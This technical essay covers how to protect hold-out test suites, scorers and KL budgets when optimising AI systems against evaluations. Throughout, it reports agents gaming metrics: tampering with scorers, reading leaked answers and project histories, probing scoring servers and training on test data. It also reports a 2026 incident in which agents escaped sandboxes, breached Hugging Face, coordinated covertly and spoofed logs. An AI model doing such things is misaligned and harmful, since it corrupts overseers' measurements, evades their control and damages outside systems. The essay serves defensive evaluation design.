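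Code length also matters. A judge can read an entire contest solution, but the reference programs in SpecBench average 19,500 lines. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with judges, and that judges did substantially worse on repairs to real software projects than on contest problems.

The two studies also measured different things. EvilGenie tested whether a submission was a hack, so it counted an honest program that ran too slowly as a false alarm. SpecBench measured how much of the specification a program met, and by that measure a program that is too slow has failed, whatever the reason.

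Perhaps the most important difference for someone running an optimisation loop is that EvilGenie's agents were trying to pass tests and weren't rewarded for a judge's approval. If they had been optimising for the judge's verdict, it would probably have become less accurate, as happened in Wang's training runs. EvilGenie's results are therefore a good reason to have an independent model read the code in addition to using a hold-out suite, but they only weakly support dropping the suite.

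### Splitting the suite and freezing the split

Wahi's procedure is to run the whole suite once on the unoptimised system, then divide the cases so that both parts have the same proportion of passes and failures. This is stratified sampling, and it matters most when the suite is small. Suppose 30 of 100 cases fail at the start and a developer holds out 19 at random. The hold-out suite will contain 5.7 failing cases on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. One draw might contain three failing cases, so that the pass rate starts at 84% and only three cases can improve, while another might contain nine and start at 53%. Stratifying keeps the number of failing cases at about six.

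Where there are enough cases, the split should be stratified by question type and difficulty as well as by pass or fail. Yue and Vance's models lost ability on one type of question while their overall rates looked normal, and Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. Related cases should stay on the same side of the split. If the agent can see six of ten clauses from one contract, the other four are not really new. No way of splitting helps with wrong reference labels, because they end up on both sides.

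After that the split should not change, because redrawing it each round quickly uses up the unseen cases. With 19 cases held out of 100 and a fresh draw each time, only about four would have stayed hidden through the first two rounds, and the optimiser would have worked on all the others.

### How many cases a hold-out suite needs

A pass rate from a hold-out suite is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of cases. If each of n independent cases passes with probability p, the standard error of the measured pass rate is

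√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a pass rate p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a pass rate of 70%, that is 10.5 percentage points with 19 cases and 2.3 points with 400. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so a 70% pass rate on 19 cases can't distinguish a system that passes half the time from one that passes nearly always.

| Cases | Standard error at a 70% pass rate | Value of one case |
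|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.9 points | 25 points |
| 8 | 16.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 19 | 10.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 1 point |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 0.25 points |

The 19-case row describes Wahi's largest hold-out suite, which was held out from a suite of 100 cases. One round of optimisation raised the visible pass rate by 11.1 percentage points and the hold-out rate by 10.5. Wahi thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence and treats this as the only claim of generalisation that the work can support. But the gains amount to nine of the 81 visible cases and two of the 19 held-out cases. If only two held-out cases changed result, and each was equally likely to improve or worsen, both would improve one time in four. Rerunning an unchanged suite could also shift the result by a case. The gain may well be real, but two cases are weak evidence for it.

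Wahi's other hold-out suites had four to eight cases, which is enough to detect a collapse but little else. Wahi does not use a hold-out for suites with fewer than 20 cases in total.

Comparing two versions of a system on the same cases is more precise than the table suggests, because cases that both versions pass or both fail add almost no noise. Let g be the share of cases that change from fail to pass and l the share that change from pass to fail. The standard error of the net change, g − l, is

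√( (g + l − (g − l)²) / n )

If 8% of 400 cases improve and 3% get worse, the net gain is 5 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Testing each version on its own set of 400 cases would give a standard error of 3.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain with the same mix of improved and worsened cases at the usual 95% level, a developer needs about 340 cases.

Related cases reduce the precision again. Ten clauses from one contract tend to pass or fail together, so the formula for correlated judges applies here too. If 400 clauses come in groups of ten and the correlation within a group is 0.2, they are equivalent to 400/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 143 independent cases. The standard error at 70% is then 3.8 points rather than 2.3.

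Computation, as well as labelling, limits how large a suite can be. In the one run for which Wahi kept full accounts, running the evaluations used about 45 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with about 15,000 for diagnosing the failures, writing new instructions and reviewing them. A hold-out suite doesn't have to run every round, though, and running it less often also reduces the loss of reliability that comes from repeated use.

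### Keeping the answers and the scorer out of reach

Even a large, well-designed hold-out suite can't be relied on if the agent can read its answers or change its scores. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (March 2026) tested protections against each problem separately, using agents that edit code to train small machine-learning models for credit scoring, image recognition and sentiment analysis. To protect the scores, they used a locked scorer, which calculated the result with clean code stored outside the agent's workspace, so the agent's changes to its own copy had no effect on the result. To protect the answers, they denied access to the test data, so training code got an error when it tried to open those files.

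The researchers ran 120 scripted attacks per setting for each of two language models. They also ran "natural" agents, which had instructions to improve the score but none to cheat.

| Protection | Scripted tampering with the scorer | Scripted reading of test data | Natural runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always succeeded | Always succeeded | 50% |
| Locked scorer | Always blocked | Always succeeded | 0% |
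| No access to test data | Always succeeded | Always blocked | 50% |
| Both | Always blocked | Always blocked | 0% |

Each protection stopped one attack and had no effect on the other, so a developer needs both. The natural agents never tried to read the test data, but that finding covers only two small models (the larger has about 7 billion parameters), so developers should still protect the data. The 50% figure pools two agent designs, and it would be the same if one design always edited the scoring script and the other never did.

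The added running time depended on what the agents did. With agents that made no changes, full protection added about 2% to the median running time. With natural agents, locking the scorer added 25% to 31%, partly because those agents triggered more evaluations and each one needed a trusted calculation. Denying access to the test data added only a few per cent. The protections operated inside the agent's own process, and Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that their logging could miss files opened by a separate program. They did not test escapes through the operating system.

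Answers are safer on a separate machine than behind file permissions. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the grader ran outside the agents' sandbox (a restricted environment that separates a program from other systems) and recalculated the expected outputs on hidden data. Agents could still find shortcuts among the files left in the workspace. One task asked for certain entries from a large log, and an agent found a folder of precomputed answers that the task description hadn't mentioned. Thaman notes that the workspace followed common practice and contained no deliberately planted weaknesses.

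Thaman then removed files the agents did not need, protected the paths used in grading, randomised intermediate results and checked each step. Averaged over 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents had not needed the exploits. The measures worked much better together than any one did alone. But exploits became more common on harder versions of the tasks, even for two models that had shown none on the standard versions.

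A project's version history can contain the answer to a test task, and it is easy to overlook. Many coding benchmarks restore a real project to its state before a bug was fixed and ask the agent to fix the bug. If the project's full history is still in the folder, the agent can find the original fix there. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. During one training run, the score on a benchmark of this type jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed a similar rise, and they found that the agent had been reading the solution from the history.

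Deleting the later history stopped that, but agents then looked for the original projects online. Poolside blocked GitHub, which hosts most of them, even though the evaluation software needed it for installation. Agents also tried web archives and package registries. Some tasks can't run without a network connection, so Adams and colleagues concluded that benchmark design alone could not solve the problem. Telling the agent not to look up solutions reduced the cheating but didn't end it. Developers who write their own hold-out cases and never publish them have less of this problem, because agents can't find the solutions online.

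The remaining way for information about the hold-out cases to leak is through feedback. In Wahi's system, the components that diagnose failures and write new instructions have no tools and are given only the visible cases. After each round, the controlling program takes a single number from the hold-out suite, the pass rate, and no component reads the individual failures. A pass rate on 19 cases has 20 possible values, so it carries at most 4.3 bits, whereas a list of which cases passed carries up to 19. The failed cases and their expected answers would reveal far more than either. A mechanical check also rejects any new instruction that tells the system to open files or run commands. Over about fifty rounds, Wahi's checks logged 13 interventions, three of which involved such instructions.

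### Canary cases

Wahi added most of these barriers after the leak in which agents could read answers in saved results from previous evaluations. Those agents scored 100% on the contract suite, against 68.1% in a clean workspace. Wahi found the same pattern in six suites, where runs with access to the saved results scored 100% and clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

A mistake in the contract suite exposed the leak. The reference answer for one case required the system to flag a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal breach of the rules. An honest analysis would not have produced that answer, but the agents passed. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and calls them canaries, after a security technique in which any use of a decoy password reveals an intruder. A perfect score on a suite with a canary triggers an audit before anyone relies on the result.

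A canary can detect a leak without anyone knowing how the leak works. It also takes little work, since one extra case is enough to start with. But a system can sometimes pass one without using a leak. A lenient judge might accept an ordinary answer to an impossible question; one of Wang's judges initially accepted about a quarter of all wrong answers. A yes-or-no canary is no use, because a guess passes half the time. A good canary needs a long or arbitrary answer that a system wouldn't produce by accident, and a program that checks for an exact match.

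Some behaviour that looks like cheating is arguably reasonable. Nine of EvilGenie's problems had faulty tests, which contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several correct answers. On these problems, GPT-5 as a judge flagged code that worked out the right answer and then hard-coded the number of decimal places the tests expected. A person should therefore read a flagged run before it is counted as cheating.

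Impossible cases may also encourage cheating. Codex hard-coded answers to four of the nine faulty problems, compared with about one in 145 of the others. If a canary is among the visible cases, the optimiser gets feedback on a failure that only cheating can fix, and may keep trying to fix it. This suggests keeping canaries in the hold-out suite, or at least out of the feedback.

A canary can miss a system that cheats selectively. An agent could recognise that the canary is impossible and fail it on purpose, which Wahi has not observed but does not rule out. More ordinarily, an agent might look up answers only when it is stuck. If it does so on 30% of cases, chosen at random, one canary will catch it 30% of the time and five will catch it 83% of the time. Canaries also detect only leaked answers, so they would not have caught the preamble that fooled the judge of reasons.

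### The Hugging Face incident

All these measures assume that the agent cannot escape its sandbox. In July 2026, during a test on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped theirs and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that such evaluations ran in a secure environment. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

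Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the benchmark. An investigation the following month instead reconstructed their motive as understanding how the ExploitGym scorer worked, according to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators were two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

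*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood investigator's own summary, fits that explanation. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheated results. In both the July and August accounts, the agents were pursuing a higher score. The August account deserves more weight because the investigators studied the agents' behaviour from inside OpenAI, although six days is a short time for an incident of this size.

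The scorer's code needs as much protection as the answers, since an agent that knows how the scorer works can target its weaknesses. Separate sandboxes may also be less isolated than they look. Greenblatt reports that in the incident about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to noze, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

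Logs are vulnerable too. Greenblatt says the agents tried to tamper with them, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Developers who plan to audit suspicious runs need a copy of the logs that the agents cannot write to.

OpenAI reported that agents had used an internal software store to communicate with one another in May, and that agents compromised the same store in early July and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on the company's own account, that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. Contact between agents that are supposed to be isolated is enough reason to stop an evaluation, even before anyone knows whether it has changed a score.

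## How often a hold-out suite can be consulted

A hold-out suite can become less reliable with repeated use even if no agent ever sees its cases. Wahi points out that a pass rate alone still carries information if it repeatedly influences which version the developer keeps or when the run stops. Each such decision favours versions that happen to suit those particular cases, so after enough decisions the hidden score is too high for the same reason as the visible one.

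Suppose an optimiser produces 100 candidates, each with a true pass rate of 0.50. A developer tests them on the same 200 hidden cases and keeps the one with the highest score. Each measured pass rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 0.035. The highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected candidate scores about 0.59. It would still pass only half of new cases. With 2,000 hidden cases, the selected candidate would score about 0.53.

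That calculation assumes that all the candidates existed before the test. In an optimisation loop, the result of one test helps determine the next candidate, so the usual corrections for multiple testing no longer apply. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began its formal study.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much adaptivity matters. Suppose the 200 cases are yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored above one half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. After 500 submissions, the vote would score about 0.81 on the hidden cases, while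 the best single submission would score about 0.61. The vote would still get only half of any new questions right, because the attack gives no information about how to do the task.

### A limit on the bias

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit that covers both situations:

average bias ≤ σ · √(2I)

The bias is the selected candidate's measured score minus its true score. For a pass rate on n independent cases, σ is 0.5/√n. I is the mutual information, in nats, between the final choice and the candidates' scores on this suite. If the developer fixes the choice in advance, I is zero and so is the bias. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good candidates, I is log 100, or 4.6 nats. For 200 cases, the limit is then 0.11, not far above the actual bias of 0.09.

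The hidden cases can affect a loop's final choice only through the answers the loop receives. A yes-or-no answer, such as "accept" or "reject", carries at most one bit, which is 0.69 nats, so fifty such answers carry at most 34.7 nats. With 200 cases, the worst-case bias is then 0.035 × √69.3, or 0.29. With 2,000 cases, it is 0.09. For k one-bit answers and n cases, the worst-case bias is about 0.59 × √(k/n).

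| One-bit answers | 200 cases | 400 cases | 2,000 cases | 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Exact scores can use up the suite much faster, because a pass rate on 200 cases can carry up to 7.7 bits. Wahi's largest hold-out suite has 19 cases, so ten exact pass rates would put the limit at 0.89, which rules out almost nothing.

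These are upper limits, and the bias in most loops should be well below them. If the loop can accept at most five of its 50 proposals, only about 2.4 million sequences of answers are possible. That lowers I to 14.7 nats and the limit for 200 cases from 0.29 to 0.19. Large real differences between candidates also reduce the bias. If one candidate has a true pass rate of 0.70 and the other 99 have 0.50, the good one will win on almost any 200 cases, so the result carries very little information about the particular cases used. The formula limits only the average bias, so a single run can exceed the limit. It also doesn't account for the judge's errors, which inflate the score on new cases as well.

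### Thresholdout

Since the damage depends on the information released, a developer can put a program between the loop and the hold-out suite to release less of it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed one called Thresholdout. It holds both the training set (here, the visible suite) and the hold-out suite, and starts with a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget. For each candidate it does the following:

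1. It calculates the candidate's average score on each set.
2. It compares the difference between the two averages with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the visible score, which the loop already knew.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the hold-out score plus random noise and deducts one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

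Suppose a candidate scores 0.80 on the visible suite and 0.78 on the hold-out suite. Thresholdout will probably return 0.80, which shows only that the two scores roughly agree. If a later candidate scores 0.91 and 0.79, it will probably return 0.79 with a little noise added and count that answer against the budget. The noise hides how individual cases affected the answer.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 10,000 attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and hold-out sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the ordinary hold-out set, which the analyst had already used to choose the attributes. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was within about 4 percentage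 points of the true accuracy. When the researchers made 20 attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

The theorem behind Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value. This holds while the number of candidates whose visible score is wrong by more than half the tolerance is below the budget. The number of hold-out cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, so queries that find no disagreement add very little to it. The theorem assumes that the hold-out cases are independent draws from the population of interest. The analyst may choose queries in any way, even to cause overfitting, but can learn about the hold-out cases only through Thresholdout's answers.

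Under the theorem's formula, the guarantee requires about 7 million cases for 100 queries, a budget of five, a tolerance of 0.10 and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's parameter values are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment used settings too weak for the proof to cover. A developer with a few hundred cases can still use the design, but the guarantee won't apply.

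Thresholdout also needs adjusting when the hold-out suite is deliberately harder than the visible one, as in SpecBench. The two scores would differ from the start, and ordinary queries would soon exhaust the budget. The theorem allows any estimate in place of the visible score, so a developer could use the visible score minus the difference measured on the base policy. A one-sided version draws on the budget only when the visible score is too high, which is the error that matters here.

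### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. It needs no visible suite for comparison. The organiser sets a margin, and the program handles each submission as follows:

1. It calculates the submission's score on the hold-out cases.
2. If that score beats the best reported score by more than the margin, it reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
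3. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

With a margin of 0.05, the reported score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. Every other submission returns a score the entrant already has. The whole exchange can therefore be described briefly, which limits overfitting.

The Ladder guarantees that the reported score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. With a suitable margin, its error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n cases. If exact scores are reported instead, the error can grow as √(k/n), and the majority-vote attack achieves this rate. Like Thresholdout's guarantee, the Ladder's assumes independent cases but holds for any strategy the entrant uses. With 100 submissions and a margin of 0.05, the theorem requires about 40,000 cases to give 95% confidence that the reported score is within 0.10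 of the truth.

The Ladder's guarantee is possible because it covers only the best submission. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen submissions. But this restriction makes overoptimisation harder to detect. If true quality starts to fall, the Ladder keeps repeating the old best score, so the developer needs another measurement to tell whether quality is flat or falling.

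Choosing the margin in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets its own. It compares the new submission with the previous best case by case and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. This version has no proven guarantee, but it resisted the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels well, while exact scores became strongly biased. It ranked 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a competition website, nearly the same as exact scores did. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder did no harm.

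Several agents working in parallel can defeat the Ladder if each has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that, for binary classification, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Agents that share results should therefore share one Ladder.

### Human competitors

In practice, people have reused test sets for years with much less overfitting than these limits allow. Bertran, Roth and Wu summarise the two main studies in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial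 overfitting.

There are several plausible reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. Mania and colleagues (2019) argued that competing models make similar predictions, so a hundred of them have fewer chances of a lucky score than a hundred independent models would. The test sets are also often large. The photo-quality contest, for example, used 3,600 cases for its public leaderboard. None of these factors protects a small suite from an optimiser that uses the score at full precision.

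### Automated agents

Bertran and colleagues tested whether the human record also holds for AI agents. They had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and reward modelling. The agents trained models, received scores on a validation set and decided what to try next, for up to several hundred iterations. The researchers measured overfitting with a separate hold-out set that the agents never saw. Validation and hold-out scores stayed close together on all eight tasks.

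The researchers then replaced the score with one bit, which showed only whether a model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, agents given this bit did as well as or slightly better than agents given the full score. Withholding the exact score may therefore reduce performance little in a loop that makes improvements of this size.

One-bit feedback also gives tighter guarantees than the original Ladder. With 5,000 cases, at most 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the general bound puts the first accepted model's true accuracy within 2.4 percentage points of its measured accuracy, and the seventh's within 4.7. With 400 cases, these margins widen to 8.4 and 16.6 points.

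The validation sets were large, ranging from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, with 5 million tokens of text for the language-modelling task. If 300 equally good candidates compete on 5,000 yes-or-no cases, luck raises the winner's score by about 2 percentage points. On 200 cases, it would raise the score by about 10. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary search by agents does not quickly make a large suite unreliable, but it doesn't show the same for a suite of 200 cases.

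The runs also did not reach thousands of submissions. Even at that scale, simple selection would do limited damage, since the best of 5,000 equally good candidates on 5,000 cases gains less than 3 points by chance. The greater danger is that an agent uses its submissions to learn about individual cases, because the resulting bias can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. The Decoder's *claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an automated researcher that recovered test labels by trying different answers and watching how the scoring server responded. If the server returns exact scores, an agent can do this by changing one answer at a time. The Ladder would usually hide the effect of a single answer because that effect is smaller than the margin.

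Bertran and colleagues also found that their agents could overfit badly when given direct access to the validation examples and told to maximise validation performance by any means. In some tasks, the researchers also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. Under these conditions, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hold-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because the agent had trained on validation examples.

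Developers could adapt the test that caught these overfitted results. A fresh agent received the training data and a description of the method in at most 128 tokens, but no validation data, and tried to reproduce each result. A description that short can hold a general method but not a large number of memorised answers. The agent reproduced none of the 38 overfitted results, and it also failed to reproduce six of the other 64.

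Instructions not to overfit are a weaker safeguard. In a discussion of *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, one experimenter describes telling Claude that its true goal was to do well on a hidden test set and that it should not overfit the validation set. Claude had to make 20 submissions, and the last 13 were variations of one algorithm with different random seeds. If such variations are equally good, the best score among the 13 will be about 1.7 standard errors too high on average.

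*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, cites experiments by Toledo and colleagues (2025) on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions. Choosing each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the difference to agents gaming the metrics they reported and to the use of one validation set for both search and final selection. But choosing by test score also favours submissions that were lucky on the test set, so the difference probably overstates the harm from overfitting.

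### Selective reporting

Overfitting can also happen after the optimiser has finished, when a developer tests several versions and publishes only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

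If 27 variants were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the top scorer would appear about two standard errors better than it was. Readers of the leaderboard couldn't correct for that without knowing about the other 26. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, though they disclose this and ran private variants of their own to measure the effect. They recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time.

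The same rules make sense inside a company. A suite's log should record every query from every team and every abandoned run. Otherwise, ten teams might each consult the suite five times and believe they have used it sparingly, although it has been consulted fifty times in total.

### A monitoring set and a final set

A developer who wants feedback during a run and a trustworthy score at the end needs two hidden sets. The monitoring set guides the run, and its score gradually becomes less reliable. The developer doesn't use the final set until they have chosen one version to test. Wahi recommends an untouched final set once the monitoring set has become part of the development loop.

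Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives an example of the division. Its agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, improving their methods over many iterations against visible safety benchmarks. Anthropic then tested the best method for each on a held-out benchmark and in open-ended audits, and reports that the improvements carried over. The company is reporting on its own work, but results on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised against are much stronger evidence than scores on the visible ones.

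The formula for one-bit answers gives a starting point for the monitoring budget. Keeping the worst-case average bias below 0.10 takes about 35 independent cases per answer, and keeping it below 0.05 takes about 140. A monitoring set of 400 cases allows eleven answers at the 0.10 limit and two at the 0.05 limit. Since ordinary loops seem to cause much less bias than the worst case, a developer might reasonably allow more answers, provided the final set is large enough to detect the difference.

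The developer should fix the number and timing of consultations before the run starts, for instance one every ten rounds. Each consultation should return only whether the current version beats the previous best by a set margin. A cautious margin is two standard errors of the case-by-case difference, or about 3 points for 400 cases when 8% improve and 3% get worse. If a person needs the exact score to decide whether to stop, seeing it also counts toward the fixed number of consultations, because the decision affects the result.

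The final set gives an unbiased estimate as long as the developer tests one version and reports the result whatever it is. Running the base policy on the same cases shows how much the system has improved. If the developer uses the set to pick the best of three finalists, the winner's score is already somewhat inflated. If the result is disappointing and the developer revises the system, the final set has become a monitoring set, and the next version needs a new final set.

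Rules for retiring cases have less evidence, but some follow from the same reasoning. A case should leave the hidden sets as soon as its text, answer or individual result reaches the optimiser or anyone who writes changes to the system, though it can still be useful in the visible suite. Agents sometimes put such cases into training data. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can train language models, recorded 23 signs of contamination across five agents. One agent loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit.

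When the monitoring set's budget is used up, the developer should move the whole set to the visible suite. An already opened final set can replace it, with the earlier use counted against its budget, and newly written cases can form the next final set. Retiring individual cases because the current system fails them raises the pass rate without improving the system, so developers shouldn't do it.

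New cases should come from the same source as the old ones and go through the same labelling process. Even then they may be harder, as the new image test sets seem to have been, so a lower score does not prove that the system overfitted the old cases. To check, the developer can run both the base policy and the current system on the old and new sets. If both lose 6 points on the new set, the new cases are probably harder. If only the current system loses 6 points, its earlier gain probably depended on the old cases.

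## Setting a KL budget

A hold-out suite can show that a run has gone wrong, while a KL budget limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. A developer has to choose both the size of the budget and the method of measuring KL, because different methods can give very different figures for the same policy.

### A penalty or a hard budget

Reinforcement learning usually applies the limit as a penalty. Training then tries to maximise

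average proxy score − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β is the price of each nat in score points. A hard budget has no price. It asks for the highest average proxy score among all policies whose KL divergence is at most K nats.

The penalised problem has an exact solution. For one input, let r(y) be the proxy score of output y, and consider the policy

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of the score in the penalised objective, π₀ cancels and the objective becomes

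β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore the base policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

Under this solution, a one-point advantage in score multiplies the odds of one output over another by exp(1/β). That is a factor of about 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. β is measured in score points per nat, so a good value for one judge may be useless for another. If a judge starts marking out of 100 instead of 10, β has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences on questions where the scores hardly differ, while β stays the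 same.

A KL penalty and a hard KL budget lead to the same policies. Suppose the best policy for some penalty weight β has a KL divergence of exactly K. Any policy with a higher average score and a KL of K or less would also do better on the penalised objective, so no such policy can exist. The best policy for β therefore also solves the hard-budget problem for K. A smaller β corresponds to a larger budget, until the policy produces only top-scoring outputs and extra budget makes no difference.

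If the base policy's proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, reweighting the policy by exp(score/β) raises the mean score by s²/β and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence K is s²/(2β²), so the gain in proxy score is s · √(2K). Halving the penalty β doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence. With s equal to 1, for example, a β of 0.5 gains 2 points at 2 nats, and a β of 0.25 gains 4 points at 8 nats.

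Real scores aren't exactly normal and training may stop well short of the optimum, so choosing β does not determine the KL divergence in advance. A developer who needs a hard budget has to measure KL during the run, then stop or raise β as KL approaches the limit.

### Estimating KL during training

Nobody can add up the KL formula over every text a language model might produce, so training software estimates it from samples. A model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The log-ratio for a whole output is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied the two most common estimators. If ρ is the base policy's probability for the sampled token divided by the current policy's, they are:

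K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

If the current policy chooses "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the base policy chooses "yes" 40% of the time, K1 is 0.223 when the sample is "yes" and −0.182 when it is "no". K3 is 0.023 for "yes" and 0.018 for "no". Both average 0.020 nats, the true divergence, but K3 is never negative and varies much less from sample to sample.

A KL estimator that is correct on average can still push training in the wrong direction. The effect depends on whether the software subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, because the two produce different updates. With K1 in the loss, the updates from the penalty average out to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. K3 in the loss, the usual choice for GRPO, does restrain the policy, but it approximates a different divergence, measured token by token from the base policy to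 the current policy. Of the four combinations of estimator and placement, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average, and only when the policy trains on outputs sampled from its current version.

Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition maths. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, and K1 in the reward gave better results. With the Qwen model and a β of 0.05, its scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on maths tests and 19% higher on science tests, which were outside the training subject. Smaller values of β worked better in both stable settings. This doesn't justify using a small β with a fallible judge, because these runs used an exact answer checker, which made false rewards much less of a risk.

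Another problem is whether the KL is summed or averaged over tokens. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a recipe for training a model on catalytic materials, averages the log-ratios over the length of the output. An average of 0.02 nats per token is 1 nat for a 50-token answer and 10 nats for a 500-token one. If a policy learns to score higher by writing longer answers, the average may stay the same while the divergence of the whole answer grows. The best-of-n formula and the scaling laws below use whole outputs, so a budget based on them applies only to the summed log-ratios.

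Averaging the KL over tokens doesn't necessarily weaken the penalty. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) sets out a GRPO objective that also averages the score term over tokens, so the balance between the two is unchanged. But if a developer subtracts the average KL from a single score for the whole answer, the penalty on a 500-token answer is 500 times weaker than if they subtracted the summed KL with the same β.

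KL figures also depend on the reference policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO runs that measure KL from the snapshot of the policy that generated the latest batch. This figure can stay small throughout training even if the policy has moved far from where it started. To enforce a budget, the developer needs the summed KL from the original base policy, whichever KL the training loss uses.

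### Two laws for the rise and fall of quality

The main evidence that quality peaks at a particular KL comes from Gao and colleagues. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters in place of costly human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each judge, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the base policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the scores to a variance of one.

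As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

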